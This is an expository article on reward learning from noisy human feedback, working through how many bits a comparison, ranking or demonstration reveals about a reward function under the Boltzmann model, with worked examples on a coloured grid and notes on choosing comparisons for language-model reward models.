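# How much one demonstration, comparison or correction reveals about a reward function when the human is noisy

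## Feedback as a noisy choice, and how its information is measured

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. It estimates a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for better. For many real tasks, such a rule is hard to write well by hand, so researchers have a machine estimate it from human feedback. The person might demonstrate the task, pick the better of two attempts, push a robot's arm onto a better path or hit the off switch. (Learning from demonstrations alone is usually called inverse reinforcement learning.) Each act is evidence about the reward function, but it is never conclusive because people make mistakes. With a model of those mistakes, researchers can calculate the amount of evidence in bits.

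### A robot on a coloured grid

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a small test world that is convenient for defining terms. A robot moves around a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell has one of four colours, except the bottom-right corner, which is the goal and ends the run. When the robot lands on a coloured cell, it gains or loses an amount of reward that depends on how a person values that colour. The robot does not know these values at the start.

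One complete sequence of states and actions, here a route through the grid, is a trajectory, written ξ. A few numbers called features summarise it. On this grid the features can be four counts: how many red, blue, green and yellow cells the route lands on. The reward is linear in the features, which means that it is a weighted sum of them:

r(ξ) = θ₁ × red + θ₂ × blue + θ₃ × green + θ₄ × yellow

The four weights are the reward parameters, θ. Learning the reward function means learning θ and nothing else about the person. If the person's true values are θ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), a route over 9 red, 5 blue and 3 green cells has a reward of 4.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 5.5. Replacing two of the red cells with yellow ones lowers the reward to 3.5.

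Ghosal and colleagues considered only parameter vectors of length one and approximated the continuous space of these vectors with 1,000 candidates. The robot's prior is the probability it gives each candidate before any feedback. After an answer, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescales the results to sum to one. These new probabilities are the robot's posterior, which serves as the prior for the next answer.

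### Feedback as a choice from a set

The calculation depends on what "how likely that candidate made the answer" means. This is clear for a comparison between two routes, but less clear for a shove or an off switch, because θ assigns rewards to trajectories and a shove is not a trajectory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a treatment that covers all of these cases in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and most calculations in this field now use it. It has two parts.

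The choice set is the set of options from which the person picked, whether or not anybody laid them out. A comparison has an explicit choice set of two options, while a demonstration has an implicit one made up of every trajectory the person could have shown. On the grid, for example, 48,620 different routes lead from the top-left corner to the goal in the minimum 18 moves, and a demonstrator who takes one of them has passed over all the rest, along with every longer route.

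The other component is a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories) so that the reward function can score it. For comparisons and demonstrations, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. For an instruction such as "avoid the rug", ψ returns a uniform distribution over the routes that stay off the rug. Corrections and emergency stops have their own choice sets and grounding functions.

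Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that using an implicit choice set is risky. The robot can learn from options that nobody had to list, but it has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess can distort everything it infers. Researchers can also reasonably model the same feedback in different ways. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a series of choices among actions, one at each step, because moves in their grid sometimes go astray and the person cannot commit to a whole route in advance.

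### The Boltzmann model

The person tends to choose options with a higher reward, but not always. The usual way of writing this down is the Boltzmann model:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Z

Here c is the option the person chose, and Z is the sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in the choice set, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still call this formula the standard model of human decision-making. Developers of language models also usually use its two-option form to turn human preferences between two responses into a reward. That form depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and the probability of picking the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

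The two routes above have rewards of 5.5 and 3.5, a gap of 2. At β = 0, the rewards drop out of the formula and the person picks the better route half the time. This rises to 55% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 1. At β = 10, the person errs about twice in a billion choices. At middle values of β, the error rate depends on the size of the gap, which will be important later. For example, at β = 1, a person choosing between routes whose rewards differ by only 0.1 picks the better one 52% of the time.

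As β grows without limit, the person stops making mistakes. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* derives both extremes of β for the formula as economists use it, and shows that in this limit, options tied for the highest reward are equally likely to be chosen. If the person chose ξ⁺ over ξ⁻, the answer rules out every θ that gives ξ⁻ the higher reward, rather than just making it less probable. Every remaining θ satisfies θ · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0, where Φ(ξ) is the list of a trajectory's features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops to inequalities of this kind.

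β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. It enters the formula only multiplied by r, so doubling every parameter and halving β leaves every probability where it was. No quantity of choices can separate the two. This is why Ghosal and colleagues fix the length of θ at one, after which β alone carries the scale. Even then a value of β belongs to one task. A grid with longer routes has larger counts and larger gaps, and the same β there describes a more reliable person. To estimate β, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers need a calibration reward, meaning a task in which they already know what the person is trying to achieve. Many papers skip this and set β to 1, which has costs of its own.

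Jeon and colleagues justify this formula, rather than some other curve that rises with reward, by deriving it from a person who accepts options that are good enough. The person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy (defined below), which assumes the least beyond the shortfall itself. Maximising entropy with the average reward held fixed makes the logarithm of each option's probability a linear function of its reward, with slope β, which gives the Boltzmann formula. Each ε has exactly one β. For the two routes above, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.24, β = 0.1 to a loss of 0.90, and β = 0 to a loss of 1, half the gap between the routes.

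The derivation fixes only the average reward of a person's choices, so the modelled person will occasionally choose something terrible. Someone who accepts good-enough options in the ordinary sense would take anything above a threshold and nothing below it. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) states the result more carefully than the earlier paper did, as the maximum-entropy distribution for a human who is suboptimal by ε. The distribution is therefore a sensible default when we know how large a person's errors are but not what kind they are, though it is no evidence that real people err in this way.

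### Entropy and the bit

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum is over all possibilities. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When N possibilities are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ N.

A robot that begins with 1,000 equally likely reward functions has log₂(1000) = 9.97 bits of uncertainty. Ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the right candidate if every answer were correct and every question split the remaining candidates in half. However much feedback the robot receives, it cannot remove more than 9.97 bits on average. With 10,000 equally likely candidates, the initial uncertainty would be 13.29 bits. The amount of uncertainty a noisy answer removes depends much less on the number of candidates, because neighbouring candidates predict almost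 the same answers however finely one divides the space of reward functions.

The information gain of a query is the expected fall in entropy from one answer:

information gain = H(θ) − average over answers y of H(θ | y)

Expected information gain is an average over the possible answers, and a single answer can leave the robot less sure than it was. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that the person prefers red to blue, and the person answers correctly 80% of the time. The entropy of the robot's belief is 0.469 bits. If the answer is "blue", the robot's confidence in red drops to 69% and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits. If the answer is "red", which happens 74% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.364 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.105 bits.

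### The two-entropy identity

Calculated this way, information gain requires a new posterior for every possible answer. Ghosal and colleagues derive a form that avoids the posteriors, and it turns out to be the more revealing one as well. Written out, the expected fall in entropy is the average, over parameters and answers together, of

log₂ [ P(θ | y) / P(θ) ]

By Bayes' rule this ratio equals P(y | θ) / P(y). Substitute it, split the logarithm of the fraction into two terms, and average each one:

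information gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ)

The first term is the entropy of the answer as the robot predicts it, with the candidates weighted by their current probabilities. The second is the entropy the answer still has for an observer who knows the parameters, which comes entirely from the person's noise. In the red and blue example, the robot predicts "red" with probability 74%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.827 bits. For an observer who knows the person's taste, the split is still 80–20, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The difference is 0.105 bits, as before.

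Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, interpret the two terms as the robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty about the answer. A good query has a large first term and a small second one, meaning the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it without much doubt. If the person is shown the same route twice, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero. Yet Bıyık and colleagues proved that an older, popular criterion, which picks the query expected to eliminate the largest volume of candidate parameters, ranks two identical options as a best possible query. They also give an example in which the options differ slightly. A robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and considers any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would divide the candidates in half, but the person can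 hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the second term is nearly as large as the first.

The identity uses only the prior and the model of the person's answers, so it applies to any feedback that fits the choice formalism. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot compare feedback types by information gain and ask for the type with the most. The sum for a comparison is short because it covers only two answers for each of 1,000 candidates. There are far too many possible demonstrations to list, so Ghosal and colleagues estimated the average from a small sample of simulated demonstrations for each candidate.

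### Information is not the same as good behaviour

Bits measure how well the robot knows θ. The person presumably cares about what the robot does, which regret measures as the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Gaining more bits about θ does not always reduce regret.

Some differences between parameters never show in behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. The constant has to apply to the end state too. If it is added only to the four colours, a long route collects more of it than a short one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues catalogue many more such transformations, some of which cannot be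 detected even with unlimited data. They consider this ambiguity harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome.

Other differences could matter in principle but do not matter for the task at hand. If the robot is already sure that yellow is bad enough to walk around, it gains nothing in practice from learning exactly how bad. A robot that chooses queries for information may still ask about this, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same effect with states that the learner already knows to avoid. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) make this their main complaint against information gain in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They argue that a parameter that affects only a few trajectories adds to the entropy in the same way as one that affects them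 all. They cite an earlier result by Wilde and colleagues, in which choosing queries based on regret led to the best trajectory faster than choosing them for information.

The grid shows how large the discrepancy could be. If the 1,000 candidates lead to only 32 different best routes, with about the same number of candidates behind each, then five bits are enough to determine what the robot should do, provided they are the ones that distinguish between the routes. The other 4.97 bits make no difference on that grid, but they might on another, where the colours are arranged differently and candidates that shared a best route no longer do.

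## Calculation: the one-bit limit on a binary comparison

A question with two possible answers supplies at most one bit in expectation, so a robot that needs five bits to settle on a route will need at least five comparisons on average, however well it chooses them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give this limit as the reason a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration. The limit holds for any two-way question and does not depend on the Boltzmann model.

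### The proof

By the two-entropy identity, information gain is H(y), the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the average entropy that remains once θ is known. The entropy of a set of possible answers is never negative, so the gain cannot exceed H(y). If the robot expects the person to pick the first option with probability p, then H(y) is the binary entropy:

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

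h(p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 1/2. The gain is at most h(p), so it is at most one bit.

A comparison provides one bit only if the robot assigns both answers equal probability, which makes H(y) equal to 1, and the person would be certain of the answer whichever candidate θ is true, which makes the subtracted term 0. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the person would always pick ξ₁ under 500 of them and ξ₂ under the other 500, so either answer leaves 500 candidates.

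The limit applies to the average, and a single answer can remove far more than one bit. Suppose that the person makes no mistakes and only 125 of the 1,000 equally likely candidates favour ξ₂. If the person picks ξ₂, the robot can discard 875 candidates, and the entropy falls from 9.97 bits to 6.97. But this answer has a probability of only 1/8. The other answer discards only 125 candidates, which removes 0.19 bits. The average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits, which is h(1/8), whereas an even split always removes one bit. The robot therefore gains nothing on average by choosing questions for their unlikely answers, because the more an answer would remove, the less often it comes.

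### What errors cost

Now let the person give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever side is right. On an evenly split query the robot still expects each answer half the time, so H(y) remains 1. The subtracted term becomes h(e), and

information gain = 1 − h(e)

The last column below divides the 9.97 bits of the 1,000-candidate robot by this gain and rounds up.

| Error rate | Bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons for 9.97 bits |
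|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |

A person who is right 90% of the time gives the robot only about 0.53 bits per answer. The loss is this large because the robot can't identify which answers are wrong. A person who answers correctly 80% of the time and tosses a coin the other 20% has the same 10% error rate. If the robot could identify the coin tosses, it could ignore them and get 0.8 bits per question on average. Because it can't, it loses a further 0.27 bits.

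When the error rate e is close to 50%, a comparison yields roughly 2.89 × (1/2 − e)² bits, so halving the person's edge over a coin toss quarters the information. Raising the error rate from 40% to 45%, for example, halves the edge from 10 percentage points to 5 and cuts the information from 0.029 bits to 0.007.

The counts in the table are minimums because they assume that every question splits the remaining probability evenly, including the last ones, when few plausible candidates remain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, no finite number of answers brings the entropy to exactly zero.

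### How fast entropy can fall over many questions

Dividing 9.97 by the gain from one question also assumes that no later question yields more than the first. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, prove this for a particular kind of noise. In their model, a user sees m options, and θ determines which is truly best for that user. A noise channel may change this answer before the learner sees it, with a probability that does not depend on θ or on how close the options are.

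Under these assumptions, the response depends on θ only through the true answer, so it provides as much information about θ as about the true answer. That amount depends only on the error probabilities and on how likely the learner initially thought each option was to be best. Its maximum is the channel's capacity, C. For two options and an error rate of e in both directions, C is 1 − h(e), as in the table.

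After K questions, the expected fall in entropy is at most K × C. A learner reaches this limit if every question has the ideal split, which is an equal chance of each option when errors are symmetric. A greedy learner, which picks the most informative next question without planning ahead, is therefore optimal over the whole sequence. Earlier answers affect which question is best, but each question can still reveal up to C.

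This requires that an evenly split question always exists. With a linear reward, a comparison between two options divides the parameter space with a flat plane through the origin. Suppose 30% of the robot's probability lies on the plane's left side. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the left side then holds 70%. If the prior is smooth, the share changes without jumps and passes through 50% on the way. Pallone and colleagues extend the result to more than two options. It holds only if the learner can invent options freely, which isn't possible with a fixed catalogue like that of a shop or library. A slightly uneven split loses little information, though, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal split. With 10% errors, a 60–40 split still yields 0.51 bits.

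They also connect bits to prediction. Suppose that the learner must guess which of n randomly drawn options the user would choose. By a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the chance of a wrong guess is at least

(H − K × C − 1) / log₂ n

where H is the entropy of the user's choice before any questions. If 16 options are equally likely, H is 4 bits, and after two comparisons with 10% errors the learner will still guess wrong at least 48% of the time. For n = 2 the formula gives zero or less, so it says nothing about the case that matters most here. What it does establish is that a learner cannot predict choices among many options well without first reducing entropy.

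The reverse does not follow, so they tested it in simulation. The options were 13,108 physics papers, and the simulated users answered at random 30% of the time. One learner chose questions to gain the most information, and the other to minimise its next prediction error. Each did better on its own measure, but the differences were small. This is some reassurance that a robot choosing questions for information will also learn something useful, although predicting a reader's choices is an easier test than planning a route with low regret.

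### When the error rate depends on the question

Pallone and colleagues assume that a close call is as reliable as an easy one. Under the Boltzmann model it is less reliable, so an even split is no longer enough to make a comparison informative. The 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues turns their plate-reaching example into one about a car learning how fast to merge into traffic. Every speed from 20 to 30 mph is treated as equally likely, and the question is "24.9 or 25.1 mph?"

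Suppose that β = 1 and that the reward falls by 1 for each mph between the car's speed and the one the person wants. The two options then differ in reward by at most 0.2, the person picks the better one 55% of the time, and the answer gives the robot 0.007 bits. The question "20 or 30 mph?" divides the range at the same point, 25 mph, so the robot is just as unsure what the person will say. But the difference in reward is now as large as 10 for someone with a strong preference, and only people who want about 25 mph find the choice hard. The answer to this question gives the robot 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

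The older criterion from the previous section, known as volume removal, cannot distinguish between these two questions. The score it gives a query is

1 − Σ P(y)²

where the sum is over the possible answers and P(y) is the probability that the robot gives each of them. With two options this equals 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1/2. Only the robot's forecast enters the formula, and the person's own doubt appears nowhere. This is why two identical trajectories, which have p = 1/2 by necessity, get the top score despite an information gain of zero, the lowest possible.

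Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. According to Bıyık and colleagues in the 2019 paper, this was because the optimisation is so hard that the search usually stops at a local optimum, which is a more useful query than the true optimum. In their simulations of four tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, the robot learned faster when it chose queries by information gain, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. But those users followed the same Boltzmann model that the robot used to choose its queries, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that people find the same queries easy.

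The guarantee for greedy learners also weakens when errors depend on the gap between the options. The 2019 paper claimed that greedy information gain comes within a fixed factor of the best sequence of questions. The 2020 paper withdrew this claim because the proof needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, that information gain lacks. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) adds that the greedy choice can be far worse than the best plan in contrived cases. The K × C result therefore applies when the noise doesn't depend on the gap, but under the Boltzmann model the greedy rule is only a heuristic, though one with a good record.

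### Raising the limit with more answers

The proof uses the number of possible answers only once, to show that the entropy of a two-way answer is at most log₂ 2, or one bit. With K possible answers, the limit is log₂ K bits. Asking for the best of four routes can yield up to two bits, and the best of eight up to three.

A full ranking can yield much more, because K options have K! possible orders. Myers and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices. The person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. The limit for the ranking, log₂ K!, is the sum of the limits for these choices. The middle column below uses the symmetric noise of Pallone and colleagues, with one answer in five chosen at random.

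| Options shown | Best of K, no errors | Best of K, one answer in five random | Full ranking, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.15 bits | 4.58 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.84 bits | 15.30 bits |

A ranking of four routes settles six pairwise comparisons, but it carries less than six bits because some of the results follow from the others. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, the robot already knows that A ranks above C. Having few features can lower the limit further. When the reward has only two features, at most 12 of the 24 possible orders are consistent with some θ, so the limit drops from 4.58 bits to 3.58.

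The table also makes the generous assumption that people choose no more randomly among eight options than between two. Pallone and colleagues recommend their symmetric model only for small sets, because an option's position in a long list may influence the answer. Long rankings also make the information gain harder to compute. Because eight options have 40,320 possible orders, Myers and colleagues estimate the gain from a sample of simulated rankings. They use rankings despite this difficulty because their robot learns from several people with different tastes, and pairwise answers alone cannot always distinguish those tastes.

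An easier change is to let the person say that two options are about equal, which raises the limit from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person notices. At β = 1 and δ = 1, a person comparing two routes with a reward gap of 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time and picks the worse one 5% of the time. Without the third answer, the same person would pick the worse route 12% of the time. An answer of "about equal" also indicates that the two rewards are close.

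A slider on which the person marks how much better one option is can reveal even more. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, shows that if the person makes no errors, a mark partway along the slider confines θ to a plane, whereas an ordinary comparison confines it only to one side of a plane. The limit depends on how finely people can use the slider, and with 11 distinct positions it is 3.46 bits.

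### What repeated comparisons measure

Entropy is a good measure of how much one answer changes a broad belief. For a long series of comparisons, statisticians more often use Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers let us estimate θ near its true value.

Let d = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂) be the difference between the two trajectories' features. The gap in reward is θ · d, and the person picks ξ₁ with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ · d)). Let y be 1 if the person picks ξ₁ and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the answer's probability is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to θ is β(y − p)d. Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Since (y − p)² has an average of p(1 − p), the result is

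Fisher information = β² · p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The last factor is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ × dⱼ. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out, the second derivative of the log-probability does not contain y, so a comparison adds the same Fisher information whichever answer the person gives. (Statisticians call the two-option Boltzmann model the Bradley–Terry model.) Information from separate answers adds up, and after many answers the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the robot's posterior, so more information in some direction means less remaining uncertainty there.

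A single comparison informs the robot about only one direction, whereas a demonstration can cover several. The two grid routes from the previous section differ by two red cells against two yellow ones, so d = (2, 0, 0, −2) and every entry of the matrix that involves blue or green is zero. Even if the person answered this question a thousand times, the robot would learn only the difference between the values of red and yellow. To cover all four parameters, it needs at least four pairs with linearly independent differences.

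Along that one direction, the information is greatest at an intermediate level of noise. For a fixed pair with reward gap g, the information about g is β² p(1 − p). This is zero at β = 0, where the person picks either option with equal probability, and it approaches zero for very large β, because 1 − p shrinks faster than β² grows. It peaks where βg · tanh(βg/2) = 2, which gives βg = 2.40 and p = 0.92. So a fixed pair is most informative about the size of the gap when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time.

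The robot can estimate the gap in reward between two routes from how often the person mistakenly chooses the worse one. Someone who never errs would choose the better route every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10, so the robot would learn only which one is better. If the person chooses the better route 92% of the time, the standard error of the estimated gap after 100 answers is about 15% of the gap. At 99.9%, those 100 answers would probably contain no mistakes, and the robot could infer little more than a lower bound on the gap.

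This also means that under the Boltzmann model, repeating one question can yield more than one bit in total. Each doubling of the number of answers eventually adds about half a bit, because the error frequency gives a more precise estimate of the gap. In the model of Pallone and colleagues, repeating a question cannot yield more than one bit, because the repeats only confirm which option is better. The gain under the Boltzmann model requires the person to consider the question afresh each time, and someone who remembers their last answer will not. It also requires the robot to know β already, because choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this last limit as a Fisher information matrix for the two unknowns with a rank of at most one.

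This is consistent with the earlier table, in which fewer errors were always better, because the table measures what a robot learns about which half of its candidates is right, while the 92% figure applies to a robot estimating the size of one particular gap. A robot that can choose its pairs can also benefit from a very reliable person by showing two options that differ greatly in their features but have almost the same reward, which keeps p near 1/2 and makes d large.

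### Choosing comparisons for language models

This formula is useful to developers of language models, who train reward models on large numbers of human comparisons and would like to pay for fewer. A common shortcut is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs of responses where the current reward model puts p closest to 1/2. This has the same flaw as volume removal, because two identical responses would be a perfect choice by that criterion. Fisher information avoids this flaw because identical responses make d zero, so the information is also zero. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls Fisher information the more principled approach.

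Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, worked out a version for neural networks. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so they treat those numbers as the features Φ and the layer's weights as θ. They use the current model to estimate p for every candidate pair, then look for the batch of pairs whose total Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant, a criterion called D-optimality. A batch of copies of a single pair would have a determinant of zero, because it gives information about θ in only one direction.

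D-optimality is closely related to information gain. If the posterior is Gaussian, doubling the determinant of its total information lowers its entropy by half a bit. The Gaussian approximation fails when the learner knows little. With β = 1, p = 1/2 and a variance of 100 in the learner's belief about the gap, it gives 2.35 bits for one comparison, which exceeds the one-bit limit proved above.

The formula gives a higher value when the difference in features is large and when the answer is uncertain. But stretching the difference in a fixed direction also widens the reward gap, which makes the answer more predictable. The value is again highest when the likelier answer has a probability of 92%. Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward differences in this sense. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about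 how good either player is.

The experiment compared eight selection methods using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000. D-optimality and a variant that also counts earlier data performed best and varied less between runs. They beat a method that estimates information gain directly, perhaps because that method needs a prior for every layer of the network. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people, so the experiment is good evidence that the formula picks useful pairs when the labels come from a consistent source, but weaker evidence that it does so when human annotators are tired or disagree.

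*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers labels from a language model that judges responses in place of people. The judge's errors may cancel out over a random sample of comparisons, but an active learner chooses its comparisons and may choose pairs where the errors all push the reward in the same direction. The paper therefore accounts for the judge's expected deviations when choosing pairs, rather than relying on a check against random pairs.

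People may split 50–50 on two responses because the responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that few readers notice. Xing models the second case as a low β for that question. The label then has nearly a full bit of entropy but carries almost no information about the reward, and a learner that seeks out even splits will tend to choose such pairs. For small β, the information in a label is proportional to β², so the number of labels needed rises quickly as β falls. By Xing's bound, it takes at least 82 labels to find out which of two options is better with 95% reliability when their gap is 2 and β is 0.1.

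It is harder to establish how much β varies between questions in practice. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, Xing found patterns that no single scale of reward can reproduce. After correction for sampling noise, these patterns amount to a loss of about 0.001 bits per comparison. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so would pooling voters who want different things.

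## Calculation: what a near-optimal demonstration reveals

A demonstrator implicitly rejects every trajectory they could have shown but didn't, and each rejection is evidence about the reward. If the person makes no mistakes, a comparison gives the robot one inequality, while a demonstration ξ_D gives it r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every trajectory ξ in the choice set. On the coloured grid, demonstrating one shortest route implies 48,619 inequalities, even counting only those against the other shortest routes. Most are redundant, but the rest can involve several features at once.

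Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug. The robot does not know how the person feels about walking on the rug, getting it dirty or reaching the goal. If the person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the robot can discard the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. If the person demonstrates the route around the rug, the robot can also discard reward functions that penalise reaching the goal, since the person could have stopped short of it, and those that favour a dirty rug, since the person could have grazed the edge.

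### Two upper limits

By the two-entropy identity, the information gain from a demonstration cannot exceed H(ξ), the entropy of the trajectory as the robot predicts it. It also cannot exceed H(θ), because a demonstration can't remove more uncertainty about θ than the robot started with.

A demonstration of twenty steps, with four possible actions at each, has 4²⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion, so it could encode 40 bits. But the robot with 1,000 candidate reward functions starts with only 9.97 bits of uncertainty, which ten perfect comparisons could also remove.

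Most demonstrations reveal less than this. Trajectory entropy reaches 40 bits only if the robot considers every sequence equally likely, including walking in circles. If the person never errs and each candidate has a single best route, H(ξ | θ) is zero and the gain equals the entropy of the best route. In the earlier example, 1,000 candidates shared 32 best routes about equally, so a perfect demonstration yields the five bits that the robot needs to act well on that grid.

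### Eight goals

In a small example, a person wants one of eight goals, and the robot considers each equally likely, so it starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. The wanted goal has a reward of 1 and the others 0. In a demonstration, the person goes to one of the eight goals. In a comparison, the robot names two goals and the person picks one.

Without noise, the demonstrator goes straight to the wanted goal and the robot gains all 3 bits. In the comparison, there is a 1/4 probability that one of the two named goals is the wanted one, and the person picks it. Otherwise, both are worth 0 and the person picks at random. The two answers are equally likely overall, so H(y) is 1 bit. The average entropy of y once θ is known is 3/4 of a bit, so the robot gains only 0.25 bits.

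The robot's beliefs give the same result. The probability of the goal the person picked rises from 1/8 to 1/4, that of the rejected goal drops to 0, and the other six stay at 1/8, so the entropy is now 2.75 bits. Each answer eliminates at most one goal, so the robot needs at least seven comparisons to be sure of the goal, which one perfect demonstration reveals.

Now add noise. Under the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator reaches the wanted goal with probability p and each of the other seven with probability q:

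p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 7)
q = 1 / (exp(β) + 7)

The robot still expects all eight goals equally often, so H(ξ) remains 3 bits and

demonstration gain = 3 + p log₂ p + 7q log₂ q

For the comparison, let s = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) be the probability that the person picks the wanted goal when it is on offer. The coin tosses still contribute nothing, so

comparison gain = 1/4 × [1 − h(s)]

where h is the binary entropy from the previous section. At β = 5, p is 0.955, q is 0.0064 and s is 0.993.

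| β | Demonstrator reaches the wanted goal | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 3 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 5 | 95% | 2.61 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 1 | 28% | 0.12 bits | 0.04 bits |

A near-optimal demonstrator therefore loses little information to noise. At β = 1, however, the demonstration's advantage over a comparison shrinks from twelvefold to threefold, because the demonstrator can end up at any of seven wrong goals and reaches the right one only 28% of the time. A person choosing between the right goal and one other picks correctly 73% of the time.

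The example puts comparisons at a disadvantage because usually neither option is the wanted goal. If the robot could ask the human to choose between two groups of four goals, with a group worth 1 when it contained the wanted goal, a noise-free answer would yield one bit. That is only a third of the demonstration's gain, but at β = 1 the same question would yield 0.16 bits, more than the demonstration would.

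### Which steps carry the information

A demonstration is a long answer, and its information is usually concentrated in a few places. Suppose that the eight goals lie at the ends of a corridor that forks three times. A demonstration takes 20 steps, and at 17 of them everyone walks straight on. The chain rule of information theory splits the total gain over the actions a₁ to a₂₀:

information gain = Σₜ I(θ; aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

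Each term is the expected gain from one action for a robot that has already seen the earlier ones. Without noise, each fork contributes one bit and the other 17 steps contribute nothing. At β = 5, the forks contribute 0.83, 0.88 and 0.91 bits, for a total of 2.61 bits when summed before rounding.

The two-entropy identity applies to each term separately. If every candidate reward function assigns the same probabilities to the available actions, the two entropies are equal and the step adds no information about the reward.

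An action that the robot cannot predict at all can still reveal nothing about the reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a 6 by 6 grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. In jail, all actions are equally good under every reward function, so a Boltzmann demonstrator acts at random. An earlier method selected the starting point whose demonstrations had the least predictable actions. On this grid it always selected jail, so the demonstrations revealed nothing about the reward. The paper's own method selects the starting point by expected information gain, which is zero in jail.

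Chance in the environment drops out of the calculation for the same reason. If the floor is slippery, where a given move ends up depends on the floor and not on what the person wants. The probabilities of these outcomes are factors in both P(ξ | θ) and P(ξ), so they cancel in the ratio that defines the gain.

But in states where the candidates disagree, the demonstrator's action must be informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of this for a Boltzmann expert. If the robot's planned action in some state has a substantial chance of being about right and a substantial chance of being poor, the expected information from seeing the expert act there has a positive lower bound.

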